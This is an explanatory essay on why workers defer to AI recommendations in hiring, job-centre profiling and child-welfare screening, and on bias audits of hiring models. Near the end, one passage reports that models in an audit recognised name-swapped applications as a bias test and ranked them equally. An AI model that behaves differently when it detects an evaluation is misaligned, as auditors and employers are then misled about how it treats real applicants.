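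A worker with little power might follow an AI recommendation because disagreeing is difficult, whatever she thinks of the recommendation (compliance), or because she believes it is right (trust). Her employer's records look the same either way, and the difference appears only when disagreeing becomes easier. If managers stop demanding explanations for overrides, a worker who was merely complying will start to override the system, while one who trusts it will carry on as before.

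Compliance and trust also need different remedies. Showing staff a system's errors can reduce misplaced trust, but it does little for someone who already knows a recommendation is wrong and is afraid to say so. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre tended towards compliance rather than trust, since they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

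### When disagreeing is riskier than being wrong

Employers may punish staff more for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it. Suppose a recruiter is reviewing a recommendation to reject an applicant. If she overrides it and the applicant turns out to be a bad hire, her manager blames her for ignoring the system, but if she accepts it and it was wrong, she can say she followed procedure. Let b be how bad a wrong override would be for her, f how bad a wrong acceptance would be for her, and q her estimate of the probability that the system is wrong.

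An override is a mistake only if the system was right, so its expected cost is (1−q)·b. The expected cost of accepting is q·f. She overrides when accepting would cost her more, which means when:

q > b / (b + f)

If a staff member loses the same from either mistake, she overrides the system whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If her loss from overriding a correct recommendation (b) is four times her loss from following a wrong one (f), she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. She will follow a recommendation that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong, even though she doesn't trust it. Dell'Acqua's model leaves this out, because the reviewer in it loses the same from either mistake and decides only whether to check.

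Extra work raises the threshold further. If every override also burdens her by c, perhaps because she has to write a justification, the threshold becomes (b + c) / (b + f). With b at 4, f at 1 and c at 0.5, the threshold is 90%. If c rises to 1, it reaches 100%, and she will accept even a recommendation that she knows is wrong.

Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose her manager notices 80% of bad hires but only 1% of good applicants she wrongly rejected, and she gets 10 units of blame for each mistake he notices. Overriding a rejection can lead to a bad hire, so b is 8, while wrongly accepting a rejection is almost never noticed, so f is 0.1. She would have to be about 99% sure the system was wrong before she overrode a rejection. When the system recommends hiring someone, the two values swap, and she would turn the person down if she were only about 1% sure the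 system was wrong. In practice she would not reject people that readily, because she has to fill the job and "the system recommended him" may excuse a bad hire. Still, the example shows why staff might challenge a system's acceptances much more readily than its rejections.

### Job centres in Poland

Clerks in Polish job centres worked under similar conditions. From 2014 the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software took eight facts from a person's records, and a counsellor filled in the rest of the 24-item questionnaire during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, and the centres had little to offer most of them. Nobody could appeal against a profile, but the counsellor could change it.

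In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so most of those who knew how still rarely did it.

One reason counsellors followed the system was that they had to type a justification whenever they changed a profile, which took time. The ministry could see every change, and a message on the screen reminded counsellors that the system recorded each one. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, adds that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In the formula, the justification raised c and the supervisors raised b. The lack of an appeal probably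 kept f low, because a wrongly classified person had little chance of getting the clerk into trouble.

Counsellors had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

These explanations largely come from one research project. It used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, published the findings in 2015. Niklas and Sztandar-Sztanderska both worked on the project, so their later articles don't independently confirm each other.

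Like an agreement rate, the figure of 0.58% doesn't measure how often clerks accepted a wrong profile. It may also understate clerks' influence on the results, since they chose how to phrase the questions and which of the set answers to tick before the software calculated a profile. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people and a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills for others. Such answers affect the score but aren't logged as overrides.

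*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by Niklas for the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. So some clerks who rarely recorded disagreement with the system may have worked around it.

There is little sign that clerks trusted the profiling system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. These answers came from centres rather than individual clerks, and a tool can be accurate but still useless. Even so, they make it unlikely that clerks left more than 99% of profiles unchanged because they trusted them. Ministry officials who looked only at how rarely clerks changed a profile could easily have concluded that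 they did.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

### Who takes the blame

Staff can also get into trouble for accepting a system's errors. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a human for a failure when that person had little control over the automated system involved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that blaming that person also hides the part played by others, such as designers and managers.

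One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the safety system had started. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had provided no direct display of the water level in the reactor, which left the operators to infer it from a misleading reading.

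The Three Mile Island operators took the blame for overriding an automatic system. Elish also discusses a safety driver who was accused of failing to override one. The self-driving Uber car she was supervising killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and she faced possible criminal charges because it was her job to take over in an emergency.

Blame for failing to intervene raises f, which should make staff override more, so fear does not always lead them to defer. If b and f are both 4, the threshold falls back to 50%. The worker is still worse off than before, because when she thinks the system is as likely to be right as wrong, she expects to lose 2 whether she follows it or overrides it. She can reduce that expected loss only by finding out more about the case, which is difficult in a four-minute interview.

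The moral crumple zone therefore explains who suffers when a system fails better than it explains why staff follow it. Staff can still follow the system despite the risk of blame if managers question overrides every week but blame them for accepting errors only after a scandal. A worker might then give little weight to a possible scandal until it happens. Elish's cases are accidents with machines, though, so applying the concept to recruiters or clerks is an analogy.

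### Recruiters who felt in control

The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 described several sources of pressure to use AI. One senior recruiter said her company was asking staff to use it. Another said that using AI to be more productive would be a company goal the following year, and that a leader had told each of them to look for ways to use it more. Others worried about falling behind competitors, or needed help with a large number of applications that they suspected AI had written.

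If staff are told to use AI to be more productive, time spent checking its output works against that goal, even though the order doesn't require them to accept whatever it produces. Some recruiters kept using tools that disappointed them. One, frustrated with the database searches ChatGPT wrote for her, said she often just tried again later.

Most of the recruiters nevertheless felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, though their accounts of how they worked often suggested otherwise. One said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. But if the agent approved the wrong people, she would be answering for choices she hadn't examined, which is close to the position Elish describes.

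AI also influenced decisions before anyone had a candidate to consider. A director of recruitment said his team didn't use AI for any real decisions, but AI transcribed the team's conversations with hiring managers about a job, picked out the themes, and generated the interview questions and scoring rubric. After that, he said, the team didn't have to do much. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

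The weights in a rubric can determine the outcome even if people award every score. Suppose candidate A gets 8 out of 10 for technical skill and 5 for communication, while candidate B gets 6 and 9. A wins by 7.1 to 6.9 if technical skill counts for 70% of the total, but B wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two count equally. An interviewer who scores both candidates carefully may not realise that the result depended on the weights.

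The director's own team used an AI-written rubric without checking it. The seventh item should not have been there, and it led to inappropriate rankings of candidates. A count of overrides would miss this error because the AI had not recommended anyone.

Summaries can have a similar effect. One recruiter had an AI tool summarise his interviews and passed the summaries to the hiring manager. A full transcript existed, but he said people very rarely went back to it. If the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager won't know to look for it.

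Not everyone deferred. One recruiter said she didn't trust AI at all for screening, and another wanted no AI in interviews. People could also trust it for one task and doubt it for another. A recruiter who saw no need to double-check the tool that filtered her applicants said she used AI all the time but found it only sometimes helpful.

The interviews are better evidence of how deference can happen than of how common it is. The researchers interviewed 22 people: 19 of the 560 they wrote to (3.4%), and three they found through acquaintances and referrals. They approached only people who reported using generative AI in hiring, so recruiters who had refused to use it are missing. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. At least six of the 22 were executives or directors of recruitment, who have more power than most staff. The researchers didn't check the AI's outputs,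 so they couldn't tell how many wrong ones the recruiters had accepted.

### How following the system can turn into trusting it

Staff who follow a system see a distorted sample of its results, which is called selective feedback. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, and 200 of them would be good at the job. The system picks 100, of whom 80 are good. The staff see that 80% of the people they hired do well, but they never see the 120 good applicants the system rejected, because those people work somewhere else.

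An 80% success rate sounds like proof of a good system, but it depends on who applied. A second employer in the table below uses a system that chooses at random, and its staff see the same result:

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Hired on the system's advice | 100 | 100 |
| Good hires | 80 | 80 |
| Success rate that staff see | 80% | 80% |
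| Success rate from choosing at random | 20% | 80% |
| Good applicants turned away | 120 | 720 |

The first system's success rate is four times what a lottery would achieve, while the second picks at random. Staff who see only the people they hired can't tell which system they have or whether it is biased. If half of the first employer's 200 good applicants were women, but only 10 of its 80 good hires were, the success rate would still be 80%.

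Compliance makes this worse, because overriding a rejection is one of the few ways staff could learn about the people the system rejects. If the second employer's recruiters hired 20 rejected applicants at random, about 16 would do well, and the recruiters might start to doubt that the system was useful. At the first employer, only about three of the 20 would do well, which would be a good reason to trust the system's rejections more. Staff who are afraid to override never run this test, so their confidence in the system grows with each good hire, whether or not the system deserves credit.

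One of Surati's interviewees, a chief executive, described a hire that shows how trust can form. She hadn't wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team knew her. But ChatGPT had shortlisted the applicant, who then did very well on a take-home assessment, so the executive hired her. The executive concluded that ChatGPT had not been biased. ChatGPT may well have corrected the executive's own bias here, but the applicant's success is no evidence of whether it was fair to the people it left off the shortlist.

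Staff who follow a system can also come to trust it because they lose skill. Suppose a recruiter is correct on 75% of applicants and her system on 70%. She has reason to trust her own judgment when they disagree. If years of accepting its recommendations reduce her accuracy to 65%, following it becomes the sensible choice, even though the system hasn't improved. A newcomer who starts at 65% and always follows the system may never become skilled enough for her disagreement to be useful.

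Some recruiters said they had become reluctant to read résumés themselves. One used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She said she would know much more if someone had trained her, and that she was "just reading from a prompter". Surati and colleagues found this dependence particularly severe among junior recruiters. One with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to become unable to do her job without it. When the interviewers asked which tasks should be off limits to AI, she couldn't think of any.

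These are a few people's accounts of their own abilities, which nobody tested. The measured losses described earlier, among doctors looking for tumours and pupils practising maths, make the accounts more credible, but don't show that recruiters lose skill at the same rate. Some recruiters also used AI to learn things they could then use without it. One learned to write Excel formulas with ChatGPT's help and can now write a common one herself. Another had AI explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates.

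None of this research followed the same workers over time to see whether compliance became trust. In the Polish case, clerks accepted nearly every profile while many job centres still considered the tool useless, which suggests that staff can comply without coming to trust a system. Their doubts may have persisted because the clerks met the people they classified, including those in the third profile. Recruiters usually don't see rejected applicants again, so they have less opportunity to become disillusioned.

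### Does having little power make people defer to AI?

Experiments by See and colleagues (2011) and by Tost and colleagues (2012) found that people with more power take less advice from other people. Whether people with little power also take more advice from AI may depend on why they take advice. The effect could well carry over to AI if they lack confidence in their own judgement, but it should be weaker if they are trying not to offend the person advising them, unless their boss chose the software.

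Four online experiments with about 1,700 participants give some reason for doubt. They tested whether people would obey an unethical instruction more readily from an AI supervisor or a human one. In the first three, participants played an HR officer who had to cut a single parent's salary by between $0 and $5,000. After they proposed a cut, the supervisor told them to make it $4,151, saying that single parents are absent more often. Participants had read that this supervisor would evaluate their performance and decide whether to promote them.

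The researchers measured how far people moved from their first proposal towards the instruction, which is the same calculation as the weight of advice. In the first experiment, participants moved 24% of the way for the AI and 31% for the human. At those rates, someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have ended at about $1,760 with the AI and $1,980 with the human. In the fourth experiment, where participants believed they were setting a real stranger's bonus, they moved 29% of the way for the AI and 40% for the human.

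Giving the AI a human-like voice and describing it as able to feel emotions didn't make participants obey it more. However, they didn't obey a human with little empathy or foresight any more than they obeyed an AI. In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the gap in obedience between the human and the AI was especially large among people who said they generally obey their superiors without objecting. These people seem to have deferred to humans more than to the position of boss.

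These experiments are evidence against the idea that workers obey a machine simply because it gives orders. They are weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the participants could see what was wrong with the instruction, which openly penalised someone for being a single parent, whereas a recruiter looking at a low score often can't see what is behind it. The supervisor also had no real power over the participants. In the workplaces Surati's recruiters described, human managers wanted the AI used, so refusing to use it would have meant disobeying a person.

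There is little direct evidence that low power causes deference to AI. The Polish clerks and American recruiters gave reasons for deferring that involve power, but nobody compared them with colleagues who did the same work and had more freedom to disagree. None of the studies here changed how much authority people had and then measured how many wrong AI outputs they accepted.

### Call screeners who overrode the score

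Workers who need permission to disagree with a system sometimes disagree anyway. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the predicted risk of a child being placed in care outside the home was high enough, the software flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

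A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done. They had data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers paid attention to the score. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they investigated only 66% of the reports that the software actually flagged, and obtained approval to close the rest. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software flagged only because of the fault.

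They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported their decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

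When the score was too high, workers showed no such clear pattern except in the highest range. One possible reason, which the data can't confirm, is unequal blame, which in this case would give workers a reason to override the software rather than follow it. Failing to investigate a child in danger is probably much worse for a worker than ordering an unnecessary visit, so she has more reason to override a low score than a high one.

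A "wrong" score in this study is one that differed from what the model should have produced. Most of the differences were small, and the model's intended score could also have been inaccurate about the family. The researchers couldn't run an experiment, because showing false scores in real cases of suspected child abuse would be unethical, so they can only suggest why the workers did well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers still had information from the call and time to check the county's records, which contained the correct versions of the data that the fault had garbled. Polish counsellors also met the person they were classifying, but usually for only a few minutes. The approval rule may have mattered too. A supervisor who signs off on an override shares the blame for it, while a Polish counsellor had to justify a change that the ministry might later question. This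 would fit earlier research, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. Staff have a reason to check the system's recommendation if they answer for the quality of their decisions, but a reason not to if they answer only for departing from it.

The call screeners had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined later, and had always worked with its scores, would catch as many of its errors.

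## Do training and experience protect people from following wrong outputs?

The Allegheny call screeners had expertise in the task itself, which may be why they caught so many of the software's errors. A reviewer might instead know how AI fails, for example that a language model can invent a qualification when it summarises a CV. Some people also habitually check what they are told, whether by a machine or a colleague.

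An employer might use "training" to mean knowledge of the job, knowledge of how chatbots fail, or the habit of checking sources, but a person can have one of these without the others. An experienced nurse recruiter may quickly see that an applicant has the wrong certificate but not know that a chatbot can make one up. A programmer may know why chatbots do this but not which certificate the job requires. Neither will catch a made-up certificate if they never open the original CV.

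### Expertise in the task

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to work out why studies of AI systems that explain their outputs disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies they collected found evidence of it and four did not.

All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on a task from their own work. Three of the studies that did find it also tested experts this way, but their evidence was much weaker. Another two tested people with relevant expertise on something they didn't normally do, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The other five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, and gave them tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that found automation bias add up to ten here, not nine, so there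 must be a miscount somewhere in the review, but it is still clear enough that the bias showed up less often among experts doing their own work.

Studies that use paid online participants may overstate how often people follow wrong outputs. These participants usually want to finish quickly and move on to the next job, and they have no stake in the answer. Suppose a task pays $1 and takes four minutes with careful checking or two without. Skipping the checks raises a participant's earnings from $15 an hour to $30. These participants also tend to know little about the subject, so they are less likely to notice an error even if they check.

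However, some employees also gain by accepting the system's answer, such as a recruiter whose manager counts how many applications she clears. Online participants may therefore be a poor guide to how motivated experts behave, but a better guide to how people behave when their job rewards speed.

The review can't separate expertise from motivation, because the experts doing their own kind of work probably both knew more and cared more. The tasks also differed. In most of the studies that found automation bias, people had to predict something, which is harder than judging a present fact. The evidence about experts is also limited, because only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

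Experiments on hiring are less encouraging. HR employees in the German series followed wrong advice much as students did, and hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. But participants had little chance to use what they knew, because the first experiment allowed very little time and the second involved equally good candidates.

### Knowledge of how AI works

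Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, generally found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. The researchers also asked four groups who they thought would be keener, and between 64% and 74% of each chose people who understand AI better.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer went with a rating about 0.05 points lower, so students ten answers apart would differ by about half a point. In another study, of 401 online participants, those who knew less about AI reported using it more often over the previous six months.

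Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a model writes a poem are more likely to be awed by it, and awe makes them more willing to use it. Yet in a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, where people who knew more about AI had the stronger preference for it.

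None of these studies measured whether anyone accepted a wrong output. A student who would let the chatbot write the assignment and then check its facts scored 4 on the scale, while one who would rewrite a chatbot's draft scored 3. Someone who checks carefully can therefore still get a high score. The results suggest that people who know little about AI will encounter more of its errors because they use it more, but they don't suggest that these people will miss a larger share of the errors.

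Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, came closer by recording what people did with advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then saw a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers used a single measure of each person's AI background, which combined a short quiz, familiarity with AI, and experience using or programming it.

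When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

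If this is right, a short introduction to AI could make staff more reliant on it. But changing one's answer can be the right decision, and these percentages combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Suppose two people each see 100 recommendations, half of them wrong. One switches to the recommended answer 25 times, always when it is right, and the other switches 16 times, always when it is wrong. The first person relies on the system more but makes better decisions. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

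### Cadets and doctors with training in AI

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, where AI is part of the education. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to spot the error themselves.

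Cadets did this in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These rates look low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and background, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The two groups were counted as rejecting right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, but these figures seem to include people who didn't reject it. The number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice was included. That would include rounds in which people already had the right answer, saw the AI agree and had no reason to change anything. The similar rates therefore may not show that the cadets became better at resisting errors without becoming more suspicious of advice in general.

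Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI help explain the cadets' lower error rate, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, and they answered in 2025, after chatbots had become common, whereas the public answered in 2022. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would give 50%. People who are close to guessing have little reason to defend a first answer. Yet neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted errors once the researchers accounted for group, so something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the cadets.

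*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether AI training is enough to keep doctors from following wrong recommendations. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

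Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The training did not fully protect these doctors from following wrong recommendations. It may still have helped, but there is no way to tell because every doctor in the trial had taken the course. Part of the gap between the groups may also reflect good advice that the first group missed, since the other doctors received correct recommendations for all six cases. The trial is not evidence about hiring, although the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a recruiter usually spends on a résumé.

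### The habit of checking

It is harder to study whether some people check AI output more than others. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) and collected 936 examples of how they had used AI at work. All used such tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), a news report on the survey. Those with more confidence in AI tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to report more.

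This fits the idea that people check when they believe they could do better than the system. But the workers were describing their own thinking, and nobody tested how well they caught errors. A worker who misses an invented figure in a summary doesn't know she missed it, so she may remember checking the summary carefully. Someone who considers herself skilled may also like to think of herself as thorough, so the two answers could be linked however carefully she actually checks.

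The survey also can't show whether confidence in AI leads people to check less, or whether they became confident after checking for months and finding few errors. In the second case, checking less could be sensible. Thinking harder also doesn't guarantee a better decision, as when recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode a system that was always right.

Some evidence suggests that checking is a skill people can use deliberately. Kahn and colleagues cite a review, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), which found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to verify outputs independently. These designs, like warnings given just before a task, change what people do while the prompt is in front of them, which is different from a habit they would bring to any system. None of the studies here measured people's general habit of checking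 and then planted errors to see who found them.

### Cause or companion?

Lack of expertise in a task probably causes people to miss errors, at least when recognising the error requires knowledge. Beck and colleagues' participants, for example, missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who are suspicious of an output still need to know the rules to recognise such errors, although their suspicion might lead them to look the rules up.

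Following a wrong output counts as over-reliance only if the reviewer could have found the error, so an employer who looks only at the rate of over-reliance may conclude that useful training has failed. Suppose a system makes 20 errors, and a new recruiter could recognise five of them. She catches three and lets two through, so she over-relies in 40% of the cases where she could have found the error. After training, she could recognise 15, and she catches eight. Her over-reliance rate has risen to 7 out of 15, or 47%, but the number of errors that get past her has fallen from 17 to 12.

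Knowledge of AI and the habit of checking its outputs are at most correlated with lower reliance, and not consistently. Staff with little training often have junior posts, heavy workloads and little authority, any of which could explain why they follow the system. Reliance may also cause inexperience, as with the junior recruiters who relied on ChatGPT so much that they feared never learning to do the work themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of staff, leave another group untrained, and give both the same mix of right and wrong outputs at a normal working pace.

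Training that helps staff recognise wrong recommendations may not change what they do. A recruiter who fears blame might override a recommendation only if she is more than 80% sure it is wrong. If training raises her certainty about a particular error from 30% to 75%, she will recognise that the recommendation is probably wrong but still approve it.

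## Who is harmed when hiring recommendations are wrong?

When a recruiter approves a wrong rejection, most of the harm falls on an applicant she never meets. Candidate Skills Match, a tool made by the business software company Workday, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match on a scale from "strong" to "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Suppose a qualified bookkeeper describes her experience in unusual terms, and the tool rates her "low". The recruiter has 300 applications and opens only the highly rated ones. The bookkeeper gets a rejection email, and the hiring manager interviews five other people.

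Several people could have stopped this. The vendor could have tested the tool on applications like hers, and the employer could have compared the tool's ratings with its recruiters' judgements before using it. The recruiter could have opened some of the low-rated applications. The manager could have asked whom the shortlist left out, but he sees only five names, so the recruiter is the last person who can see both the rating and the application. The bookkeeper could have objected if she had known that software rated her.

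If the tool wrongly rejects a bookkeeper, the employer loses whatever the bookkeeper would have done better than the person it hires instead, which may not be much. The recruiter usually escapes blame because such mistakes rarely come to light. If the tool wrongly recommends hiring someone, the employer pays a person who can't do the work, the recruiter may get the blame, and the new employee may lose the job within months. Existing staff may also lose their jobs when a system wrongly rates them.

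### Which groups do the models favour?

A tool's mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Researchers often look for this with name audits, in which a model judges identical résumés under different names. An early example, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The study put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and checked which résumés were most similar to real job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of cases, and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black male names did worse in 100% of cases.

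These percentages seem to count statistical tests rather than applicants, since they match 23 and 3 out of 27, the number of combinations of three models and nine occupations. They don't show how large the gaps were. The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. Matching the names differently could change which race the models favoured in most cases.

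Audits of newer models mostly find gaps in the other direction, or none. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to offer applicants a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results aren't statistically significant after correcting for testing many models. The other four showed no clear gap.

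The results for gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. For comparison, an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American employers found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White names. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence that older models in general favoured White men.

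A model that favours one group on average can also make many individual decisions against that group. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names more than any other model did. In 3,643 cases, about 15% of the total, it gave different answers to two applicants who were identical except for their names. The 3.0-point gap implies that it accepted only the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 of these cases and only the White-named applicant in about 1,460.

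*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulation of hiring based on these summaries, outcomes became less stable, but no one group was consistently harmed. An audit that compares group averages might miss this instability.

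The size of the gap also depends on how realistic the test is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in earlier tests, but they no longer worked once these details were added.

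*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction. In hiring decisions, the estimated racial gap was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. However, this figure averages the five models, so a one-point gap in a single model would move it by only 0.2. The prompts also lacked the details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, an effect about as large as any demographic difference.

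Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equally and usually identified the exercise as a fairness or bias test when asked. The researchers therefore had to mix candidates of different quality to get informative rankings. An employer that runs only the obvious test may get a reassuring result that is a poor guide to how the model ranks real applicants.

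Some recent findings point the other way. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers reading advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black personas expressed the least interest, at about 6.8 out of 10. This measures simulated applicants' interest, not recruiters' decisions, but it suggests that an advertisement's wording can bring out bias. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when comparing candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

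A recruiter therefore can't safely correct for a model's bias by assuming that it discriminates against women or Black applicants. If the model already favours them, her correction will make the bias worse. Following the model is no safer, since participants in the earlier experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues adopted a model's bias whichever group it favoured.

### When many employers use the same model

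An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, but this helps less if both use the same model. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, the same people every time, and everyone applies to ten employers. At each employer, a reviewer independently reverses a wrong rejection with probability r. The share of qualified applicants who fail everywhere is:

share shut out everywhere = 0.3 × (1 − r)^10

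| Chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong rejection (r) | Qualified applicants shut out everywhere |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.03% |

If the employers used ten unrelated models and nobody reviewed the results, about 6 in a million qualified applicants (0.3^10) would be wrongly rejected by all ten. Ten unrelated models and one shared model both wrongly reject 30% of qualified people's applications, so an employer that measures only its own error rate can't tell which situation it is in. With unrelated models, a qualified applicant gets about three wrong rejections on average and still has about seven chances. With a shared model and no review, 30% of qualified applicants get ten wrong rejections and the rest get none.

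In the table, even reviewers who miss nine errors in ten cut the number of people shut out by almost two-thirds, but this assumes that they miss errors independently of one another. If every reviewer noticed the error for the same half of wrongly rejected applicants, and none noticed it for the other half, each would still reverse 50% of wrong rejections, but 15% of qualified applicants would be shut out, rather than 0.03%. Reviewers who all see the same low score and the same AI-written summary could easily miss the same errors. Where recruiters never open low-rated applications, r is zero.

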